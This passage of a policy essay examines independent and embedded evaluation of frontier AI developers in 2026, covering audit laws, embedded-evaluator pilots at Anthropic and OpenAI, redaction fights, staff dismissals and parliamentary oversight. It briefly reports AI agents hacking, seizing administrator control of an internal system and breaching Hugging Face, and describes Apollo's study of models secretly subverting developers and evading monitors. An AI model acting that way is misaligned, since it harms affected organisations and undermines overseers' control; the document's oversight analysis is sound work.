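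Illinois's SB 315 requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits of their compliance from January 1, 2028, and to publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). These developers will no longer be able to avoid outside review altogether, but they will still commission the audits themselves. AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing led by Brundage, endorsed the bill and has piloted a way to give auditors secure access.

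### Whether companies act on the findings

Good access is of limited use if no one acts on the problems testers find. *Audit Cards* (2025) argues that audits can hold companies to account only if the evaluations behind them are rigorous and inform decisions.

The best evidence on this comes from *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study from Harvard University's Belfer Center. The researchers collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 separate findings about frontier models. Using the developers' own safety frameworks, the researchers classed 211 of these findings as evidence of a possible safety hazard traceable to a particular model or developer.

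Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of them, or 86%, the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response counted only if the company took a particular measure, such as adding a safeguard or changing the model, and explicitly credited the finding. Governments and other policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

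The 86% figure doesn't mean that companies ignored all of those findings. A developer may have fixed a fault quietly, or announced a repair without mentioning who found it. It may have had good security reasons to say little. But outsiders can't distinguish these cases from ones in which the company did nothing. The study also covers only published reports, so it can't show how companies respond to confidential ones. Its results still give reason to doubt that better access will be enough. Stephen Casper, the study's first author, also helped write both *Frontier AI Auditing* and the proposal for three access levels.

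Besides access, the Belfer Center recommends formal mechanisms for response, repair, verification and follow-up. In the university example, the contract could give the developer 30 days to answer the finding about Portuguese and let the group repeat its 600 requests after the repair. The developer could then publish the repair date and the new failure rate without revealing how anyone got past the filter.

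## Evaluators inside the companies and their right to publish

Evaluators who test a model from outside depend on what its developer shows them. Embedded evaluators work inside the company with access close to an employee's, so they can also study how staff train, monitor and use the model. METR staff began working inside Anthropic in August 2026, and OpenAI announced its own programme in November. The two companies' agreements with evaluators are in effect a small field trial of embedded assessment, although each company chose its own evaluators and negotiated terms with them separately.

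Much of the demand for evaluators inside the companies came from the Hugging Face breach. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. An evaluator who has only the model also can't see whether the company's monitoring covers every use of it or how staff respond to warnings, and both affect how dangerous the model is.

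### What the company heads promised

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which committed the company to embedding evaluators. Amodei said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". On September 12 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that giving independent evaluators "employee-like access" was a great idea. A few days later OpenAI added that assessors should have "editorial independence". Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also publicly supported embedded evaluators.

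An open letter of September 18, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), tried to pin these promises down. More than 100 people signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, and staff of several evaluation organisations. It sets five conditions:

- Evaluators are independent. AI companies don't own or govern them, have no other significant business with them, and never make payment depend on the findings.
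- Each company hosts several organisations with different expertise, and they can report where they disagree.
- Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms. The company can redact only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security, and only through a time-limited process. Evaluators can also speak directly to the company's board.
- Companies don't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, whether through lawsuits or by cutting off their funding.
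- Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, asks for much less. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the accord fits on one page. Its "four layers of controls and auditing" include external evaluators and independent oversight by the board. President Trump called the accord "morally binding". Its audit clause commits each company to partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator, but a company could do so while showing that partner very little.

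This difference mattered within two months. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that OpenAI presented its November agreements as meeting its commitments under the accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz finds the claim about the accord plausible but thinks the agreements fall short of what Altman promised.

### What the agreements cover

Anthropic announced its partnership with the consulting firm Accenture on September 18 and its arrangement with METR on October 15. It also works with SecureBio and is in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a non-profit research laboratory) and Goodfire (a company that studies what happens inside models as they run).

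| Agreement | Subject | Access | A limit on what readers will learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | How much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research | Internal tools, data and staff interviews | Anthropic may redact anything non-public |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Dangerous abilities, alignment and safeguards | Comparable to an employee's | No agreed standards for reporting |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developer | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | OpenAI must confirm what staff say |
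| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest training run of its kind | Versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | The first phase covers one run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's alignment tests work | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts | No results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Faults that appear during training | Models' internal activity | Findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

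METR's work at Anthropic comes closest to the September promises. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR staff got nearly the same access to tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, along with company hardware and a place to work. The open letter asked for roughly this kind of access.

The OpenAI pilots are narrower. Transluce will have six weeks, starting in early December, and Apollo Research has four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce's chief executive had signed the open letter two months earlier, in a personal capacity, yet the pilot falls well short of what the letter called for. That suggests evaluators have little bargaining power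 when the alternative is no access. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a deeper assessment in early 2027.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). An investigator could learn a lot from those messages. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face breach describes on-call staff advising that a test could continue, and people discuss decisions like that in chat but rarely record them in formal documents. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

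Transluce's agreement also prevents it from publishing results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will test at least one. OpenAI never meant to release the research model that did most of the hacking in July. If a similar model did badly in Transluce's tests, Transluce could not include the results in its public report. The Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, would still see them because Transluce will give it the unredacted findings.

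### Who pays the evaluators

According to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but companies give it free use of their models. Transluce is not accepting payment for its pilot either, but OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs and provides equipment and office space.

Anthropic pays Accenture for embedded evaluation. In its announcement of the deal, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says that no settled system exists for paying independent evaluators. It also says that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years.

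The open letter allows payment that doesn't depend on the findings, so the fee alone would not break its conditions. But the letter also rules out evaluators that have other significant business with the company they evaluate. Accenture might fail that condition, because it helps businesses adopt Anthropic's Claude models under a partnership the two companies announced in December 2025. Still, Accenture's revenue is around $70 billion a year, so it could survive losing Anthropic as a client more easily than a small evaluation firm could.

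Goodfire's independence is also questionable. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI reportedly considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. It may still make OpenAI's models safer, but Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so outsiders can probably expect less from Goodfire than from the other three.

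### How Apollo's terms work

Apollo Research's agreement sets out in most detail what happens when the evaluators and the company disagree about publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will examine whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them, or those of their successors. OpenAI has broken this down into four claims for Apollo to assess:

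- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developer.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- If a model reasoned about it, OpenAI's staff or systems could detect this.

Apollo will publish two reports, one on the claim about training and one on the other three claims. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and how far readers can still assess them.

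Suppose Apollo finds that one kind of training reward made models more likely to hide their mistakes. OpenAI could ask Apollo to leave out how the reward worked, since a rival could copy the method, but it could not ask Apollo to leave out the finding because of embarrassment to the company. If the omitted details were the main evidence for the finding, Apollo could tell readers so.

This right helps with a problem described in Dye's model of disclosure, where a company with bad results can pass for one with no results. Under Apollo's terms, readers know that evidence exists and which conclusion it supports, but not what it contains. Because an unfavourable finding will often involve confidential details, OpenAI could object to a passage partly because it is unfavourable and cite only confidentiality, the permitted reason. The rule would be easier to enforce if a neutral person could read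 the disputed passage.

The rules on conversations are stricter. Apollo may speak with employees on a list that OpenAI has approved, and it can ask to talk to others. If anyone else contacts Apollo, it must bring in OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

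For example, an engineer might mention that a monitoring system was off for a fortnight in October. Apollo could look for the gap in the monitoring records and publish what it finds. If it can't see those records, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the story. The rule protects readers from rumours and honest mistakes. But OpenAI also learns what its engineers have been saying, and on a small team it may be easy to guess who said it.

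### What Reuters learned about the negotiations

The companies had been negotiating over publication for some time before these terms came out. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (October 13, 2026) cites two people familiar with the talks who said Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

The companies feared that findings would reveal trade secrets, and that evaluators would take what they learned to a rival. To prevent this, the negotiators discussed having company employees observe the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Observers would make it hard to have the candid, private conversations that the open letter calls for. The bar would be manageable if it applied to individuals, but if it applied to whole organisations, METR could not embed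 staff at Anthropic and OpenAI at once, and few other organisations have its experience.

A third person told Reuters that the information companies most want to protect often overlaps with what evaluators need to judge the risk. For example, rivals would like to know how much computing power a company uses for training, but that figure also helps evaluators judge how fast the company's models are likely to improve. Both companies were also preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, which gave them another reason to worry about leaks and bad news.

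*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes principles that OpenAI published on September 22. They would give companies time to fix problems before evaluators publish their findings, and would let companies ask for redactions. A delay makes sense if a report describes a weakness that attackers could use. It is harder to justify for a finding that a company ignored a warning, because attackers can't use that finding.

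Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. The company therefore gives evaluators deep access and relies on them to share evidence and reasoned conclusions. The commercial argument is weaker than the security one, because a company benefits directly from keeping its trade secrets while the public bears part of the risk. But without some protection for trade secrets, companies would probably not let evaluators in, since no law requires them to.

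### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Two days after the White House accord, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to the opinion article *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026). The company later repeated the accusation without giving further evidence.

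The researchers dispute this in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They write that they do not believe they ever dealt with outsiders beyond the mandates of their jobs, and they deny leaking a story to The Information about models whose reasoning would be harder to monitor. Each gives a separate account:

- Korbak followed OpenAI's policies as they then stood, at a time when the company was still writing policies for an investigation without precedent.
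- Balesni was working on an agreement between companies to keep models' reasoning readable. Board members and senior executives knew about the work, and Balesni removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
- Wang still had access to an executive's email because OpenAI's IT staff had failed to remove it. After opening a sensitive message by accident, Wang reported it within minutes.

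Balesni also says that OpenAI explained its loss of trust by saying he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". If that is accurate, OpenAI objected to the amount of contact as well as to any particular disclosure.

Outsiders can't settle who is right. Employers often have legal and privacy reasons not to publish the evidence behind a dismissal, so OpenAI's silence is weak evidence for either side. Both accounts could even be true. If rules were changing during the investigation, an employee could have followed normal practice and still broken a procedure as the company later interpreted it. Koch and the article's other writers also have their own point of view, since they describe themselves as people who help AI whistleblowers speak out.

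Korbak and colleagues say that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. They have friends at the company and may well know, but they also have a grievance, and nobody has surveyed the staff who remain. Still, their explanation of how the fear would spread is easy to believe. An employee who sees a colleague dismissed for unclear reasons after months of contact with evaluators has good reason to say less to evaluators. SB 53 wouldn't help much, because it protects reports to the authorities and to certain people inside the company, but not reports to embedded evaluators.

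The three researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. They also worried that the company would use their dismissal to narrow auditors' access. In November OpenAI introduced its list of approved contacts. The list gives staff some of the clarity the researchers wanted, but it is restrictive. It is unknown whether the dismissals had anything to do with the list, since OpenAI's worries about trade secrets would have been reason enough to introduce it.

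### What METR could publish about Anthropic

The first results came from METR's work at Anthropic. Earlier press coverage had emphasised METR's freedom to publish. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that the company could not veto the evaluators' conclusions. This turned out to be true, but the company could veto the publication of evidence.

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They put in the equivalent of two and a half people working full time. They held around fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

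On November 5 METR published its main finding, that Anthropic is probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. A year would now bring about sixteen months of progress at the earlier rate if the figure is 1.3, and three years' worth if it is 3. The higher figure would leave legislators much less time to react.

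The estimate relies partly on an index that combines many test scores. On Anthropic's version of the index, progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR says the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. METR also guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%.

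Readers can examine that index, but they can't see much of the other evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some of the redacted evidence was hard to describe without revealing it.

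In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) regrets the redactions but treats the conclusions as important. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the report, METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. NPR reports that the findings prompted calls for new regulation, so a conclusion can affect the political debate even when most of the evidence is missing.

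METR's second document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), compares what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models was low in mid-July, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold by then.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and confidential versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the confidential version, it gave a central estimate just below two and thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one indicator in the confidential version implied a figure of 1.97. The public statement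 was consistent with that figure but did not show readers how close it was to two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

This is the clearest benefit of the trial so far. Nobody outside the company could have noticed the difference between the two versions, and METR was able to report it without publishing the private one.

In May, METR (2026) had already found that an earlier version of the same section, in Anthropic's February risk report, did not adequately support its conclusion. METR then updated its review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make. Its judgement of the company's redactions has also varied. In October 2025, METR (2025) reviewed a report on sabotage risks and found the redactions justified on balance and accurately marked. The difference in subject probably explains some of the change, because evidence about how fast a company's research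 is moving is more valuable to rivals than most evidence about sabotage.

### How much of the evidence should come out

Ajeya Cotra of METR argued for evidence transparency in September, before any of these results appeared. Cotra argued that the science of loss-of-control risk is very young and companies' safety claims are mostly too vague to verify, so outside investigators should produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can, as other scientists do.

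Publication would let companies learn from each other. Competitors find it socially and legally hard to share details in private, so they rely on each other's public documents. Publication would also bring in scientists outside AI companies. Cotra notes that they would suffer from a catastrophe but gain much less than company staff from moving fast, so they might favour stricter standards. Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable.

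The alternative is to let evaluators study private evidence and tell everyone else what they conclude. Anthropic's approach leans this way. Buck, a researcher at Redwood Research who compared types of risk assessment on the forum LessWrong, calls this "evidence-laundering", without meaning it as a criticism. The term applies when a report's conclusion rests on facts the report doesn't state, as when an evaluator writes that things look fine on the basis of private facts. It doesn't apply to a specific statement such as "the filter stopped all 600 requests", even though readers must trust that the number is true.

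Relying on evaluators' conclusions has advantages. Evaluators can get more access if they agree to publish less, and a ministry that needs an answer this month may prefer a clear verdict to hundreds of pages of evidence. Readers also know more than they would if the company kept evaluators out. Before November, the public had only Anthropic's statement that the figure was below two, but it now has an independent estimate and a warning that the company's wording was less informative than it could have been.

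But the METR report also supports Cotra's side. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. When experts who have seen all the evidence disagree about what it means, an outsider would want to check their reasoning as well as their honesty. Cotra thought readers of the Hugging Face report could interpret it as well as its writers could, but readers of the November report can't do that.

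Anthropic's reason for redacting also conflicts with Cotra's first argument. Cotra wants rivals to read the evidence so that they can copy good safety practices, while Anthropic fears that they will copy its methods for faster research. Both can be right about different material. A description of how a company monitors its agents would mostly help rivals to be safer. The acceleration report is harder to divide into parts to share and parts to redact, because the evidence about the speed of research is also the evidence about the risk.

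Buck also points out that it is hard to decide how to rate a company that withholds evidence. If evaluators make their best guess, a company can gain by hiding bad evidence, but if they assume the worst, their ratings may be wrong, and people inside the company will know it. AI Lab Watch, which rated companies from public information, initially gave Google a poor score for security because the company disclosed so little, and some Google DeepMind staff then found its ratings less credible. Embedded evaluators can partly avoid this problem because they have usually seen the evidence, even when readers can't.

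A sensible compromise might depend on the kind of finding. If the finding is a simple fact, such as whether a company ran a promised test, a trustworthy evaluator's word is probably enough. If it depends on weighing conflicting evidence, readers need most of the evidence, or at least the independent view of a second team with the same access. The open letter's condition that companies host several organisations would help if more than one of them examined the same question, but in the OpenAI pilots each of the four organisations has its own focus.

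### Both approaches against GovAI's design questions

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from GovAI, identifies seven questions that any such agreement has to settle. The table shows what each approach would need alongside what the companies and evaluators have agreed so far.

| Design question | If evaluators publish the evidence | If readers rely on the conclusion | The agreements so far |
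|---|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Broad questions that others can study further | Precise claims with clear answers | Mostly alignment, monitoring and the pace of research |
| How do they gather information? | Mainly records that they can show to others | Records plus candid interviews | Interviews at Anthropic; approved contacts for Apollo at OpenAI |
| How long do they stay? | Long enough to settle redactions | Long enough to notice what the company leaves out | Six weeks to four months for the stays with known lengths |
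| When do they work? | Early enough for other companies to learn from the results | Before the company makes its main decisions | During training and internal use |
| On what terms? | Narrow redaction rights | Strong independence, especially over money | Broad redaction rights and mixed funding |
| What do they disclose? | Methods, data and reasoning | A verdict, its uncertainty and what is missing | Verdicts, some evidence and notes on redactions |
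| Where do they take urgent concerns? | The board, then the public | A board or regulator that can read everything | Transluce can go to a board committee |

The redaction rights are too broad for evidence transparency, and several evaluators have too little access or independence for readers to rely on their conclusions alone. Under the terms at Anthropic, METR had enough access to reach a conclusion worth reading, but readers could not check the most important parts of it.

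GovAI recommends that assessments start now and cover at least three areas: monitoring of AI agents inside the company, the security controls and permissions that limit those agents, and model alignment. The pilots cover alignment well and monitoring to some extent. None of OpenAI's four pilots focuses mainly on security controls and permissions, although in July the company's agents took administrator control of an internal system before they reached Hugging Face.

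*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* also recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. A company that knows the evaluators will leave in six weeks can postpone a controversial training run until they have gone. A regular schedule would also make a missing report easier to interpret. If METR published every quarter and one report didn't appear, people would ask why. At present, a missing report may only mean that METR and the company haven't agreed on another visit.

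Escalation matters more when the public can't read the evidence, because someone with the power to act then has to read it. Transluce can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, or raise concerns with the committee directly. The committee is independent of OpenAI's management, but it is part of the board of the foundation behind the company. A regulator would be further removed from the company. The EU's code of practice already requires companies' Model Reports to describe what outside evaluators found, so the AI Office has grounds to ask for the passages that Anthropic and OpenAI removed from the public versions.

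## How legislators, civil society and researchers work without the evidence

The EU's AI Office can ask for the passages that a company has cut from a public report. Legislators, campaign groups and most researchers usually can't, so they work from testimony, news stories and tests of products already on sale. In 2026 all three groups tried hard to find out more, but some of their decisions were clearly worse because they lacked information.

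### What British MPs managed to learn

Members of the British Parliament can put written questions to ministers, and Kanishka Narayan, now the AI minister, answered several about the AI Security Institute (AISI). His October 2025 answer, *Artificial Intelligence: Testing* (Narayan, 2025), put the number of models AISI had tested at "over 30". Six months later, *Artificial Intelligence: Safety* (Narayan, 2026) gave the same number. AISI published its evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview that month, so the figure was probably out of date.

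In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI early access to their models, as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on which models it can test, because of commercial and security sensitivities. Security is a weak reason for refusing to say whether AISI had early access to a model that is already on sale. The policy also shields any company that refused access, because the government doesn't disclose which companies granted it.

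MPs have often had to learn about AISI's work from the press. In 2024 the Commons science committee worried that AISI could not get some companies' models for testing. Computer Weekly reported that the committee's source was the news site Politico. In September 2026 the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, wrote to Narayan about the Hugging Face breach. In her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she used the phrase "as has been widely reported" when describing the breach and asked the minister what reporting rules apply to such incidents.

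The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, another group of MPs, asked in July to meet AISI. By September its chair, Liam Byrne, had complained in writing to AISI's director that the request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months, and that the date AISI then offered fell in a recess when MPs would be away (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). The delay may have been due to disorganisation more than secrecy, but it meant the committee did not meet the officials who test the models during the summer of the Hugging Face breach.

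AISI finally gave evidence on October 13. According to the committee's schedule, *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026), three panels appeared that afternoon, starting an hour apart. Former company researchers and other specialists came first, then Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, then AISI and senior civil servants. The four companies had an average of fifteen minutes each, including questions. At least three sent policy executives. They can say whether their company would accept mandatory testing, but they are unlikely to know what an on-call engineer wrote on the night of an incident.

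The committee had not really asked for that kind of detail. Its announcement of the hearing, *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), lists questions it might ask the companies, such as whether the law should require safety testing before release and whether firms accept mandatory incident reporting. All the listed questions ask for opinions rather than test results or documents.

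### What the committee concluded

Five weeks later, eleven MPs from three parties on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026). They praise AISI's expertise but point out that it is not a regulator. They find that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that AISI will see new models before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) similarly credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests but warn that this work depends on the companies' goodwill.

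The MPs identify ten gaps in Britain's rules and make recommendations on each. Five of the gaps concern getting information:

- AISI has no statutory power to obtain models.
- Nobody independent has to verify companies' safety claims.
- Companies need not produce evidence of safety before a release.
- They need not report incidents.
- Whistleblowers have too little protection.

The other five concern how the state acts on what it knows. For example, it has not defined which harms and risks are acceptable, and it can't halt a model's deployment. The committee also wants a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm and a government strategy explaining how existing and new laws fit together.

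Parliament's lack of access is not among the ten, although the committee says that decisions about acceptable risk should rest with the government, "accountable to Parliament". If AISI gained a legal right to test every model but published only its conclusions, MPs would still be like the legislators in Crawford and Sobel's model, who are told that a risk is "acceptable" but can't ask why.

British committees could push harder than this one did. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) sets out that committee's power to require documents and examine witnesses, and Commons select committees have similar powers. Committees rarely use these powers against companies, and the powers are hard to enforce abroad. But in November 2018, a Commons committee investigating disinformation learned that an American software executive was in London with internal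 Facebook documents. It ordered him to hand them over and published many of them the next month, although a California court had sealed them. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so a committee could order it to produce test records without waiting for someone to bring them into the country.

The committee's report had some effect. On November 30 Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary hearing that developers should be transparent about what they know and that independent experts should check how they manage risk, perhaps from inside the companies. Byrne published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). When Byrne objected that Anthropic had just redacted much of an evaluator's evidence, Burnham replied that he had been speaking directly with the leading companies, including Anthropic, and that even they were becoming worried, but he did not address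 the redactions.

Byrne said the redacted evidence was about how Anthropic uses AI "to keep AI safe". He almost certainly meant METR's November report on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. It was a small slip, but Byrne had followed the subject closely for months, which most MPs have not done.

Burnham also told the hearing that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He gave no totals, so the comparison could mean seven reports against six, or 700 against 600. A legislator would want to know the scale when deciding how much to spend on defence.

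### Letters, subpoenas and closed rooms in Washington

Members of the US Congress have stronger formal powers. A committee can subpoena a company's documents for a valid legislative purpose, and overseeing a new technology would easily qualify. Agencies also can't use the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) to withhold records from Congress. But the executive branch limits that rule to committees and their chairs, both controlled by the majority party, so other members can only request records by letter.

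Legislators who write to AI companies tend to get promises rather than evidence. In July 2024 five senators asked OpenAI, among other questions, whether it would let government agencies test its next model before release. Within two weeks Sam Altman announced that the company was working on early access with the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI. The senators had helped to secure a public commitment, or at least to speed it up, but they got no test results. Members of Congress who demanded OpenAI's records on the Hugging Face breach in 2026 also got little.

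This could change soon. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) notes that Democrats won back control of Congress in November. From January, they will choose the committee chairs who can issue subpoenas. Enforcement can still be slow. When Donald McGahn, a former White House counsel, resisted a House subpoena in 2019, the dispute lasted two years, and a model can become obsolete in much less time.

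Closed briefings are quicker, but they limit what members can do with the information. In September 2023 more than sixty senators attended a forum with the heads of the big technology companies. The organisers kept reporters out, and the senators mostly listened. Classified briefings are even more restrictive. If intelligence officials told senators the threshold in the classified hacking benchmark that President Trump ordered in June, the senators could not mention it when debating whether it was sensible.

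The Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution and lawsuits over what they say in the chamber, but not over what they put in a press release. Their colleagues can still punish them for revealing secrets, so members usually only hint at them. In May 2011 Senator Ron Wyden warned the Senate that Americans would be "stunned" and "angry" to learn how the government was interpreting the Patriot Act, a surveillance law. He could not say what the interpretation was, and the public learned it from a leak two years later.

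Legislators can repeat trade secrets more easily than classified information, because a company can't sue a senator for a speech. But the company can decline to brief that senator again, which gives legislators who depend on voluntary briefings a reason to be discreet even when no law requires it.

### One decision that needed evidence and one that needed a government

Better access to evidence might have changed California's law in August. On August 10, a state official told legislators that SB 53 had not required a report on the Hugging Face breach. They had little to respond with, and the evidence of faked records did not come out until August 26.

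In even-numbered years the California Legislature finishes its work on August 31, and a bill must be in print for 72 hours before the final vote. Members therefore had about two days to turn the new evidence into an amendment, instead of the eighteen they would have had if they had seen it at the hearing. Companies might have lobbied successfully against a wider reporting duty anyway, but legislators didn't get the chance to consider one, and California will now take up the question in January at the earliest.

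Lack of evidence explains much less of the British government's hesitation. AISI belongs to the government and had been testing models for almost three years when senior officials appeared before MPs in October. According to Byrne's statement in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the officials admitted that ministers had still not decided how or when to act. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, also describes a government struggling to agree how far its rules should go and which risks they should address. The government had better evidence than almost any other, so the main obstacle was political.

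### How far to trust the witnesses

Nearly everyone who testified to MPs on October 13 had something to gain from being believed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told them that "the risk tolerance across the industry is catastrophically high" (Koopman, 2026, *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs*). He now runs the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of very rapid AI progress, so his reputation partly depends on such warnings.

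On the other hand, when he left OpenAI in 2024 he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose his shares as a result. This is good evidence that he means what he says, but weaker evidence that he is right about the whole industry, since he was describing several companies and had left OpenAI more than two years earlier.

Kokotajlo's account of his own experience is more useful. He said he had felt pressure to "mince my words a bit" in public, and that OpenAI had stopped some internal research and forecasts from being published. A committee can check the claim about publication by asking OpenAI which papers it held back, when and why. Steven Adler, another former OpenAI researcher, described resistance inside the company to calling its technology dangerous, but conceded that the culture may have changed since he left in late 2024. That concession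 makes the rest of his account more believable, though it limits what he can show about the company today.

Some of the testimony was second-hand. Koopman reports that a former OpenAI researcher told MPs about an Anthropic employee who had considered a 5% chance of AI plotting against humanity. The figure was a guess, and the MPs could not question the employee about it.

The companies' witnesses have the opposite bias. A false statement to Parliament could embarrass their employer for years, so the greater risk is that they give accurate answers that leave out the important part. Anthropic's witness, Lord Booth-Smith, is also a member of the House of Lords, and so of the Parliament that would pass any British law on AI. In her September letter, Onwurah raised a related concern about Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, who had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic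 and intended to keep chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds AI research. Because so few people understand the evidence, Parliament often hears about it from people with ties to a company.

AISI has a reason to stress the danger because it needs money from ministers. It also needs the companies to provide models, which gives it a reason to soften its criticism of them. Its published findings on GPT-6 Astra suggest that it hasn't done so too much so far.

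Testimony is most reliable when witnesses describe particular events they saw themselves, especially when the facts are awkward for them. It is much less reliable as a measure of how dangerous the models are, because witnesses give both the most alarming and the most reassuring estimates without the data behind them.

### A lawsuit built on public statements

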